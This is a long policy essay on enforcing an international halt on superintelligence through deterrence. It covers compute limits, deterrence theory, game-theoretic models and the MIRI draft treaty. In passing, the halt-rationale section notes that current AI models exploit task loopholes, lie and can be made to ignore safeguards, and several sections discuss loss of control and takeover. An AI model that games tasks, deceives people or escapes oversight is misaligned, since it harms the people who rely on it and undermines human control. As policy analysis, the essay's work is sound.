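# Could an international halt on AI development be enforced by deterrence?

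## The proposed halt and how AI development could be limited

An international halt on AI development would be an agreement among states to stop developing AI beyond a stated limit, while existing systems stay in use and work on narrower ones continues. Researchers, campaigners and some legislators have called for one since at least 2023. Most of them want no one to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, until its developers can show that they know how to do so safely. No such agreement exists. A state that stopped while its rivals carried on could fall behind them, so the more detailed proposals include a deterrence regime, a standing arrangement of limits, detection and threatened penalties meant to make violations unattractive. Governments can restrict only what they can find, so the reach of such a regime would depend on how developers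 make AI systems.

### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable general AI systems at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. At the core of each is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds to any input. Engineers set the weights through an automated process called training, not by hand. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and a program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions and notes that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice.

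Repeating that small step across a vast body of text takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. The total, called training compute, is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to Scher and colleagues, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A computer doing a trillion operations a second would need more than 120,000 years to do that many. Developers therefore spread the work over thousands of specialised chips running in parallel in data centres.

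After this first stage, developers train the model further on more selective material, such as examples of good answers, or math and programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. This turns a predictor of text into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out long tasks. Developers can also have a finished model use more computation on each answer, as OpenAI did with its o-series models. Scher and colleagues treat this as an early sign that capability may come to depend less on very large training runs, which would make limiting those runs less useful.

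More capable models thus come from more computing power and from better algorithms, the methods by which developers turn computing power into capability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports a correlation of over 95 percent between a model's training compute and its scores on standard tests. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.) The figure probably overstates the effect of computing power somewhat, since the developers with the largest clusters tend to have the newest methods too. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in algorithms: the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a result that takes 27,000 chips today would take 1,000 in three years and fewer than 40 in six. Progress can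 also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold by itself.

Chips are nonetheless the easier of the two to control, because they are physical objects that few firms can make. Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, writes in the magazine Persuasion that one American firm, Nvidia, dominates the design of the most advanced AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that TSMC needs. The data centres that house the chips draw as much power as small cities, and satellites can see them. Miotti mentions that the Federation of American Scientists used freely available images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. However, an observer can't tell what a data centre's chips are doing just by seeing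 the building, because the same chips can answer customers' questions or train a more capable model.

Research is harder to monitor than chips. A researcher can carry a new training method across a border in their head, and a second group can discover it independently. Scher and colleagues still hope to restrict research, because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough to cover with interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. A halt that left research alone would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters every year as training methods improved, and eventually ordinary consumer computers. Miotti similarly thinks that within a few years the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor.

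### Who asks for a halt

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, thought this far too little. In TIME magazine, his article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) called for an indefinite, worldwide stop with no exception for governments or armed forces. States would track every AI chip sold, cap the computing power allowed for training, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. Yudkowsky wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, and should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. He later explained that he meant conventional strikes and was not recommending first use of nuclear weapons.

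In a discussion of Yudkowsky's article on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that attacking a country that never signed a treaty does not enforce the treaty. Another called bombing Chinese data centres suicidal. A more sympathetic reader pointed out that Israel had bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Someone replied that in both cases a nuclear power had struck a country without nuclear weapons. That difference matters because a penalty that works against a weak state may be useless between the United States and China, which lead the field.

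Later calls for a halt drew wider support and put less emphasis on bombing. In October 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. The statement proposed no penalties for breaking the ban. The signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* quotes Prince Harry and Mary Robinson, among others.

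In November 2025, Scher and colleagues on MIRI's governance team published a full draft agreement setting out how a halt would work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above a threshold, restricts research that leads towards superintelligence, and inspects the places where chips are in use. People could go on using current models, and the draft explicitly allows specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The halt would last until researchers had a years-long record of success on the safety problems, which the team thinks could take decades. The coalition would respond to violations first with diplomacy and sanctions, keeping force as a last resort under unspecified "other means" of disrupting a dangerous project.

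Legislators took up the idea in 2026. Early that year, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, urged Britain to lead an international pause. In June Miotti proposed that countries in an agreement respond to any outsider's attempt at superintelligence with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that by September there were bills in both Britain and the United States. The MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September. It would ban superintelligence at home and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 members of the two houses of Parliament asked for government support, and that the government replied that a ban was not the right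 approach. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the American bill. Representative Yassamin Ansari has also called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

A halt is a stronger demand than a slowdown. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors want superintelligence to arrive over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have also spoken of "pacing" development. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, a September article for the British broadcaster LBC, rejects pacing because a slower route still leads to superintelligence. He wants the United States to seek bilateral agreements to prevent superintelligence and, with its allies, to deter its development anywhere.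 Later that month, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (TIME, 2026), he urged governments to act before another "warning shot".

### Why some want a halt and others reject it

The argument for a halt starts from alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Nobody can read a model's goals from its weights or write goals into them, so developers have to train a model and then test how it behaves. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still get current models to ignore their safeguards, and that the models sometimes exploit loopholes in a task or lie. If developers cannot prevent this in today's systems, they see little chance that developers will learn to control far more capable ones in time, and a failure with superintelligence might be impossible for anyone to correct. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent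 of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. The survey measures opinion rather than danger, but it shows that the worry extends well beyond campaigners. A halt would also allow time to deal with misuse, mass unemployment and the concentration of power. It would have to be worldwide, because Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

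Opponents of a halt mostly deny that the danger is real enough to justify losing AI's benefits. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a July 2026 reply to Miotti, treats runaway AI as a science fiction trope and holds that advanced AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. The same systems that could help someone design a deadly virus could help others develop a vaccine quickly, and a ban might prevent both. The reply favours government standards and testing like those applied to other technologies. Supporters of a halt can answer that they would leave narrow medical AI alone, but Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement gives up some benefits. The disagreement also matters for enforcement, because a government that doubts the danger has little reason to make sacrifices to punish others for creating it.

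### Moratorium, enforced agreement and standoff

People who argue about a halt often have different arrangements in mind. In a voluntary moratorium, each party decides for itself to stop and can resume with no penalty beyond embarrassment. The six-month pause proposed in 2023 would have been one. According to Hunt, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit, an offer that commits no one until another party acts.

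An enforced agreement, such as the MIRI draft, adds verification, meaning ways for parties to check that others comply, and penalties for those who do not. A standoff, by contrast, needs no agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues propose one called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each power refrains from a bid for AI dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. No text sets the limit, so each state judges for itself when a rival's project has become intolerable. Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states a reason to accept inspections, which could turn the standoff into something closer to an agreement.

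Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss the voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the very capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged", they write. This is a persuasive objection to a pause without inspectors or penalties, but it does not refute the MIRI draft, which has both and does not rule out force. The claim is also broader than the argument given for it. The passage includes no example of a treaty that collapsed for lack of force, and no discussion of whether sanctions, or the loss of something valuable, could also make states comply.

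The designers of a deterrence regime for AI have to define what it forbids precisely enough that a violator cannot plead a misunderstanding. They also have to specify how other parties would detect a violation in time to stop it, what would then happen to the violator, and who would act, including when the violator is the United States or China. Why states would stay in the regime may be hardest to explain. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, argues that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, fear that officials in a race would accept even a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind a rival.

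## When a threat deters

Whether states stayed in a halt would depend partly on what they expected to happen if they broke it. Deterrence tries to discourage states from an act by persuading them that it would do them more harm than good, or that it is too likely to fail to be worth trying. *What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a RAND Corporation study for the US Army, compares definitions of deterrence. The narrowest covers only military threats. A wider one adds sanctions and diplomatic isolation, and the widest also includes rewards and reassurance. Mazarr and colleagues favour the widest definition, which they call dissuasion, because governments rarely rely on threats alone. When the United States tries to keep a country from building nuclear weapons, for example, it usually offers something as well.

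### Deterring, compelling and defending

Deterrence uses a threat to keep someone from starting something. Compellence, a term associated with the economist Thomas Schelling, uses a threat to make someone act. War Room's *How Much for the Pen*, a talk on Schelling from the US Army War College, also counts making an enemy stop something already under way as compellence. According to the lecture notes *Credible Commitments*, deterrence and compellence differ in timing, initiative and monitoring. A deterrent threat can work like a trip wire. During the Cold War, the United States could announce that it would answer an attack on Western Europe with everything it had, including nuclear weapons, and then wait. Someone who wants to compel has to set a deadline, because the other side could otherwise delay forever, and then check whether it has begun to comply.

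A halt would need both compellence and deterrence. Companies in the United States and China are already building more capable models, so the coalition would have to compel or persuade them to stop, then deter them from resuming. It would also have to compel any country that refused to sign and carried on. Compelling a country is usually harder than deterring it, because the country has to reverse course in full view of its rivals and its own public.

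Mazarr and colleagues describe a similar gap between two kinds of deterrence. General deterrence works over years on governments with no pressing wish to act, while immediate deterrence has to stop a government that is about to act. A government that has already moved its forces finds it harder to back down. One that had spent a hundred billion dollars on data centres for superintelligence would be in much the same position, which is a reason to set limits that apply early in a project.

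Destroying the data centre would be what Schelling called brute force. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for military officers, distinguishes this from coercion, which includes compellence and requires the opponent to make a choice. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, it left Iraq no decision to make about that reactor. The strike could deter only by changing what Iraq, or some other government, expected to happen to the next reactor.

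Defence and retaliation are also easy to confuse with deterrence. A defence is useful when an attack comes, whereas deterrence succeeds only if no attack comes. The same troops can serve both purposes, and Mazarr and colleagues concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. Retaliation is harm done afterwards. If the violator never expected it, it did not deter them, though it may satisfy the victim and perhaps deter the next offender. Schelling argues in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), that it is the expectation of more violence that produces the wanted behaviour.

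### Punishment, denial and assurance

A state can deter by punishment, threatening harm that would outweigh the gain even if the forbidden act succeeded. It can also deter by denial, making the act likely to fail. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay that applies deterrence theory to AI, gives economic sanctions as an example of punishment and arming an ally against invasion as an example of denial. In AI, blocking a country's access to advanced chips is denial, and cutting that country out of world trade after a forbidden training run is punishment. Some measures do both, such as a cyberattack that ends a training run and destroys the expensive chips it was using.

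Mazarr and colleagues report that some classic theorists consider denial more persuasive than punishment. An aggressor can count the tanks in its way but has to guess whether a distant government will keep its promise to retaliate. Denial also tends to carry less risk of escalation. But MIRI points out that when the prize is very large, as it could be with AI, denial has to come close to guaranteeing failure, because a state may think a small chance of success worth taking.

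Either kind of threat also needs an assurance, a believable promise that a state which complies will not suffer the penalty anyway. Schelling argued that the pain must appear to depend on the victim's behaviour. A government that expects sanctions whatever it does may as well pursue the forbidden project. MIRI illustrates the parts of a deterrent threat with the American effort to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which also shows why assurance is difficult. The United States hints at military intervention and severe economic consequences if China attacks, but Beijing would have less to gain by holding back if it came to believe that Washington would support formal Taiwanese independence anyway.

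Assurance matters more if violators act from fear. Mazarr and colleagues reviewed attempts to prevent invasions and found that aggressors acted less often from opportunism than from desperation over real or imagined threats to their security or status. Heavier threats can make a desperate government more desperate, so they recommend holding firm on the limit while being flexible about the other side's security concerns. Their evidence comes from territorial aggression, and nobody knows whether governments would pursue superintelligence for similar reasons, though the fear of falling behind a rival resembles the motives they describe.

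### Seven conditions

MIRI draws on this literature to list seven conditions, all of which a deterrence regime has to meet.

1. The unwanted act requires crossing the limit. The United States has promised to defend the Philippines against armed attack. China has extended its control in the South China Sea largely by building artificial islands and sending coastguard ships, steps that stop short of such an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing.

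2. Others can monitor the limit. Cyberattacks are often ambiguous and hard to trace, a problem that *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* lists among the supposed limits on deterring them. A threat means little to an attacker who expects to stay anonymous.

3. The deterrer can communicate the limit clearly. In January 1950 the American secretary of state described a defensive perimeter in Asia that left out South Korea, and North Korea invaded that June. In 1990 American officials never told Saddam Hussein plainly that they would fight for Kuwait.

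4. The deterrer's capability is credible. Britain guaranteed Poland's independence in March 1939 but had no forces that could stop a German army there. Germany invaded in September.

5. The deterrer's will is credible. Britain did have the means to retake the Falkland Islands in 1982, but Argentina's generals did not expect it to send a fleet. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, makes the point with a chemist from a Joseph Conrad novel, who carries nitroglycerin so that the police will not arrest him. The explosive protects him only because they believe he would set it off.

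6. The cost exceeds the gain. American law required sanctions on countries that newly tested nuclear weapons, and in May 1998 Washington applied them to India. Pakistan tested its own about two weeks later. It had every reason to believe the threat, and still preferred the bomb.

7. The deterred party responds to costs and benefits. Mazarr and colleagues cite Japan's decision for war in 1941 as a leading case of a government ignoring strong evidence of the risks.

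The Japanese example is debatable. Japan's leaders faced an American oil embargo and thought their position would only get worse, so they may have weighed the costs and still chosen war as the least bad option. If so, 1941 was a failure of the sixth condition rather than the seventh. The seventh requires only that leaders take consequences into account at all, not that they be perfectly rational.

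There is some evidence that threats deter better when they are clear. Mazarr and colleagues coded 39 American attempts since 1945 to protect other countries by deterrence, and studied four cases in depth. They could identify no failure in which the United States had been entirely clear about its interests and intentions. This finding may partly reflect hindsight, because researchers who already know that deterrence failed may be quicker to judge the message unclear. Clarity also has drawbacks, since a government that names an exact limit has to prepare to defend it and loses face if it does not.

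The conditions are better treated as matters of degree than as all-or-nothing requirements. Throughout the Cold War, Europeans doubted that an American president would sacrifice New York to defend Paris, yet the Soviet Union never attacked Western Europe. This suggests that when the potential damage is enormous, deterrence can work despite some doubt about whether the threat would be carried out. However, nobody can be certain that the Soviet Union would have attacked without deterrence.

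A state's will to carry out a threat is easiest to believe in when the state is defending itself. Mazarr and colleagues consider extended deterrence, the protection of allies, more demanding because an aggressor can persuade itself that a distant protector will stay out. Enforcing a halt could resemble either case. A government convinced that a rival's superintelligence might kill the government's own citizens would be defending its homeland, but one that regarded the danger as speculative would be risking a war over a treaty clause, and the violator would know it. MIRI applies the seven conditions to the standoff proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues and finds that its main flaw is the lack of a clear limit that others could monitor.

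### When violation pays

A simple calculation shows how the conditions interact. A common formula, set out in the encyclopedia article *Deterrence theory*, multiplies the cost of the penalty by the chance that the deterrer imposes it, and compares the result with the benefit of the act multiplied by its chance of success. For a halt it helps to split up those chances and to add the danger of the technology itself. Violation then pays if

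(1 − d·e·b)(s·G − r·L) > d·e·P

The second bracket on the left is what the project is worth if nobody interferes. G is the gain from success, s is the chance of success, L is the loss if the developers lose control of the system, and r is the chance that they do. The first bracket is the chance that nobody stops the project. To stop it, others have to detect it in time (d) and impose the penalty (e), and the penalty has to end the project (b). The punishment P, on the right, falls on the violator only if others detect the violation and act.

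These are all the violator's own estimates, because a penalty it doesn't believe in can't deter it. The numbers below are illustrative, and setting G at 100 only fixes the scale.

The first example is a weak regime and a project that its owner considers perfectly safe, so r is zero. The chance of success is 0.5, which makes the undisturbed project worth 50. In this regime, d is 0.6, e and b are both 0.5, and P is 20. The chance that others stop the project is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15 percent, which leaves 42.5 of its value. The expected punishment is only 0.6 × 0.5 × 20 = 6, so violation is worth 36.5. To deter this state by punishment alone, without better detection or resolve, the others would have to raise P to about 142, which is more than the whole prize.

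If d, e and b are all 0.9 and P is 50, others stop the project 73 percent of the time. The project's expected value falls to about 13.5 and the expected punishment is 40.5, so violation is worth about −27. The violator still has a 27 percent chance of getting through, so even this strong regime depends on punishment. With P at zero, violation would have a positive expected value. That result is partly an artefact, because the formula leaves out the cost of the attempt. A real project costs billions, and a government might not spend that much on a roughly one in four chance.

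The result also depends heavily on the gain, G. If G were 300 instead of 100, the same strong regime would no longer deter. Mazarr and colleagues similarly find that whether deterrence works depends first, and sometimes decisively, on the aggressor's motivation. Hardly anyone could confidently put a value on G for superintelligence, since estimates range from a useful economic lead to permanent domination of the world.

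In the third case, the state believes that superintelligence is dangerous. s is still 0.5 and G is still 100, but the chance of losing control is 0.2 and the loss is 300. The expected gain is 50 and the expected loss is 60, so the project is worth −10 even without a threat. If others stopped it, the state would be better off by its own estimate. With these values, the project is worth less than zero when the risk is above about 17 percent. A government that put the risk at 10 percent would value the project at +20 if nobody interfered, so it would need to be deterred.

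Most of the seven conditions appear in the formula. If a state can reach superintelligence without crossing the limit, or if nobody can monitor the limit, d is close to zero. An unclear limit lowers e, because other states may argue over whether it was violated. e also depends on those states' will, and b and P depend on their capability. The formula assumes the seventh condition, that the government makes some such calculation at all.

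To account for assurance, suppose that a state in full compliance still expects to be punished with probability a, because of a false accusation or a rival's bad faith. Complying then carries an expected loss of a·P. In the strong regime, complying is better than violating by about 27. A 30 percent chance of wrongful punishment would reduce that advantage by 15, and a chance of about 54 percent would eliminate it. A regime that accuses states on weak evidence can therefore weaken its own threat, even while it catches more violators.

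The formula also oversimplifies by assuming that the government cares only about average outcomes. MIRI points out that states are often averse to risk, which would help deterrence. The formula treats a state as one decision-maker, although a president, an army and an AI company may each want something different. Mazarr and colleagues add that leaders seldom decide on aggression at a single moment, but tend to become convinced over months or years that they have no choice.

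### The fear that others will cheat first

The formula's largest omission is what a state might lose by complying. It gives compliance a value of zero, as if a state that keeps its promise will be no worse off than before. But governments compare their options, and complying may look terrible. Mazarr and colleagues give the example of Soviet leaders in 1979, who played down the risks of invading Afghanistan because they were preoccupied with the risk of losing a client state. A government in an AI halt might similarly expect a rival to cheat and win. Suppose it would lose 100 if the rival succeeded, and a project of its own would cut the chance of this from 40 percent to 10. The project would then reduce its expected loss by 30, which outweighs the −27 in the strong regime.

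How much harm this fear does depends on what a government would want if it could trust its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, begin from and then argue against the common assumption that states are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. They discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, but the reasoning also applies to superintelligence. They give each outcome a score, and only the order of the scores matters.

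| Outcome for one state | Winning looks valuable and fairly safe | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | Winning looks dangerous too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column of scores is the prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds back, racing scores 4 and holding back scores 3. If the rival races, racing scores 2 and holding back scores 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1, because a race raises the chance of several catastrophes, including loss of control, malicious use of AI and preventive war. They also lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because rivals can steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres, so the leader may never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone.

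They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. On their numbers this is only just true, because racing works as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Since racing never leaves a state worse off, a cautious government would still race. Their argument also needs the premise, which their discussion supports, that fast development makes the winner more likely to lose control of what it has built. The last column, an illustrative extension of their table, shows the result if this risk makes racing alone worth less than mutual restraint.

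That column is a stag hunt, named after a story in Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but any one of them can catch a hare alone. They would all rather have the stag, so a hunter leaves his post only if he doubts that the others will stay at theirs. With the scores in the table, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust isn't enough, because even a state that is certain its rival will hold back does best by exploiting that restraint.

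A regime needs to do different things in a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which gives states information about one another, from enforcement, which changes the payoffs. In a stag hunt, information may be most of what states need, and inspectors mainly let each side prove that it has stopped. A prisoner's dilemma also requires a penalty that removes the advantage of cheating. If a penalty takes 1.5 off the scores for racing in the first column, the score for racing alone falls to 2.5, below the 3 for mutual restraint. The score when both race falls to 0.5, which is still better than being the only one to hold back. This moderate penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so the states still need to trust each other. Only a penalty above 2 would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did, and it is unclear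 who would impose one if the United States and China were both racing.

The game the states are in depends on how dangerous they believe superintelligence is. With the illustrative numbers above, a government wants the project if it puts the risk of losing control at 10 percent, but not if it puts the risk at 20 percent. The RUSI commentary in effect describes a stag hunt, since no state in it wants an uncontrollable technology. Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind officials who would race if they expected others to, and that behavior fits either game.

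The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If one sees AI as a deadly risk and the other sees it as a prize, the confident government would gladly let the worried one stop, as it would be willing to do. Reassurance would do little to make the confident government stop too. It would have to face a penalty or change its mind about the danger.

Even two worried governments might not know that they agreed. Each would have to judge the other from speeches and budgets, and a government has reasons to sound confident about its AI programme even if it is privately worried. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that expecting a race can bring one about, because preparing for it can persuade a rival that restraint is hopeless. In 2025, they did not think the United States and China were in a full race, citing the free movement of researchers and the number of models whose weights anyone could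 download. That evidence is a weak guide to how governments would act if they thought superintelligence was close.

### Why a long future helps and hinders

States that deal with each other for years can also enforce an agreement by threatening to stop cooperating with a state that cheats. Suppose that the states in the prisoner's dilemma face the same choice every year, and that after one violation both race permanently. A state that cheats gets a payoff of 4 that year and 2 in each later year, instead of 3 every year. A government then gains nothing by cheating if it values next year at least half as much as this one.

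The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that expecting a long future together discourages states from cheating on an agreement but can also delay their reaching one. States have to settle an agreement's terms before they can enforce it, and if they expect to live with those terms for a long time, each has more reason to hold out for better ones.

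A halt would invite this sort of haggling. Scher and colleagues expect their proposed halt to last perhaps decades, and over that time small differences in the limit, the number of chips each side may keep or the access inspectors get could matter a great deal. The leading state would want to freeze its advantage, while the other would want to catch up first. Development would continue during the talks, which might make delay more dangerous than in most negotiations. If both governments feared the technology enough, that danger could push them to settle, but if only one did, the other could hold out for concessions.

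Repetition also protects an agreement only while the victim of a violation can still retaliate. If superintelligence gave its owner control over everyone else, or escaped human control, no one could punish the violation afterwards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would bring such domination, and if they are right, the threat of later penalties would still have some deterrent effect. A government that thinks one successful violation could be final cannot rely on that threat, and would want a response that stops the project before it is complete.

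## What the agreement would forbid

Three of MIRI's seven conditions for deterrence concern the limit: nobody can bypass it, others can monitor it, and both sides interpret it the same way. A halt on AI also needs a limit far enough from superintelligence that others can step in before a violator gets there. A state's breakout time is the time it needs to reach the dangerous result after deciding to violate the limit.

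A limit set well short of dangerous systems forbids many harmless things, and the first violations of it will look harmless too, so governments may be reluctant to punish them. *AI breakout time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to set the limit there anyway. Existing models already help researchers build the next ones, so each advance tends to come faster than the last, and going from 80 to 100 percent of the way to a dangerous system would take less time than going from 60 to 80. The percentages are only illustrative, but if the pattern is right, a slightly more permissive limit could leave governments much less time to respond.

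### Why conspicuous lines hold better

Schelling thought that limits in war often work like focal points, the answers people settle on because each expects the other to do the same. He once asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. The station's only special merit was that each person expected the other to think of it too. In the Second World War, the armies fighting in Europe largely refrained from using poison gas on each other. Enemies could share the rule "no gas" without negotiating, whereas "some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and against whom.

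A graded limit is weaker because the values on either side of it look alike. In Schelling's example, a parent tells a child not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little, and each step is only slightly different from what the parent has just tolerated. A numerical limit can also cause disputes about measurement. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for numerical caps, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. In the 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the cap, and seismologists argued over whether the recordings supported the charge.

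### Limits on what AI can do

The most obvious thing to forbid is superintelligence itself. Scher and colleagues define it in their draft agreement as any AI so far above human performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, and a government that waited for proof would probably be too late to punish anyone. The draft therefore has the parties presume that anyone who develops AI beyond its numerical limits without authorisation is aiming for superintelligence. This spares them an argument about intentions, but it makes the ban depend almost entirely on the numerical limits.

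An agreement that banned only dangerous capabilities, such as designing biological weapons or breaking into well-defended networks, would restrict fewer harmless AI systems. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the trained system can do, but they reject the idea because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Testers would therefore discover a banned capability only after the model's weights existed and someone could copy them. They may also miss an ability that better prompting would have revealed, and rival governments would have reasons to disagree about a borderline score.

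Plan A, a proposal from the research group AI Futures Project, stops at a line of this kind. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarises it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040. Pausing this late keeps most of the benefits of AI for longer, but both countries would enter the pause with systems that could help their researchers go further, which is the concern raised in the LessWrong essay.

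Fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, has become another candidate for a ban. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to build the capacity to "pace" it through international coordination. They claimed that the companies were close to full automation. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, examined the letter's claims and reports rapid progress toward it. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed the standoff based on sabotage, are among those who see automated research as a point at which rivals might have to act.

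A company would automate its AI research gradually, so the point at which it became "fully" automated might be hard to spot. AI would first write some of the code, then run experiments, then propose which ones to run. A company that wanted to stay within the rule could keep a few people to approve decisions they no longer understood. This would all happen inside ordinary offices and data centres, and by the time it was complete there might be very little breakout time left. An agreement could still list automated research as a violation, if only to remove an excuse, but it would need other limits that apply sooner.

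### The MIRI draft's numbers

Scher and colleagues chose to limit computation because inspectors can estimate it before training and measure it during training, regardless of what the model turns out to be able to do. The table below lists their main limits. The last column gives the time that 16 H100s would need to reach each limit at half their peak speed.

| Limit | Above the limit | Time on 16 H100s |
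|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP in a training run | Approval and monitoring | 15 days |
| 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model made before the agreement | Ban | 5 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP in a training run | Ban | 4 years |

Sixteen H100-equivalents is also the largest cluster of chips anyone could keep unmonitored. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, states would have to move every larger cluster into declared facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would break the rule by accident.

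An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them at half speed perform about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ a second. At that rate, 10²² operations take just under 15 days and 10²⁴ take about four years. The draft gives about a week for 10²² operations, which would require the chips to run at full speed.

Anyone who wanted to run more than 10²² FLOP would have to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques from an approved list. An earlier version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had no approved list and treated 30 days of silence from the international agency as consent. Its limit of 16 chips was a rough number and, as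 the draft noted, twice what the book had called clearly safe.

The cap on further training looks like the weakest of the three. The owner of 16 unmonitored chips would need four years to do a new training run large enough to be banned, but could exceed the cap on further training in five months. Developers have already released the weights of many capable models, so the owner could start from one of those. The cap also applies to each run, and a developer might claim that several runs just below it were separate projects, so the parties would have to count all the further training that a model receives.

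All of these limits are well below the current frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Outside estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI probably trained its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. If each chip was only as fast as an H100 and ran at half speed for five months, the training took about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 600 times the ban's threshold. Sixteen H100s running at the same speed would need more than 2,000 years to do that much computation.

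This gap gives the draft a wide safety margin, at least as measured by the size of training runs, but it also makes the limit easy to erode. A state that trained a model with 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would break the agreement, but the model would be less capable than ones people already use every day. Few governments would impose heavy sanctions over that, let alone use force, and the state's next run could be a little larger. A coalition could impose small penalties for small violations, but it would have to do so every time.

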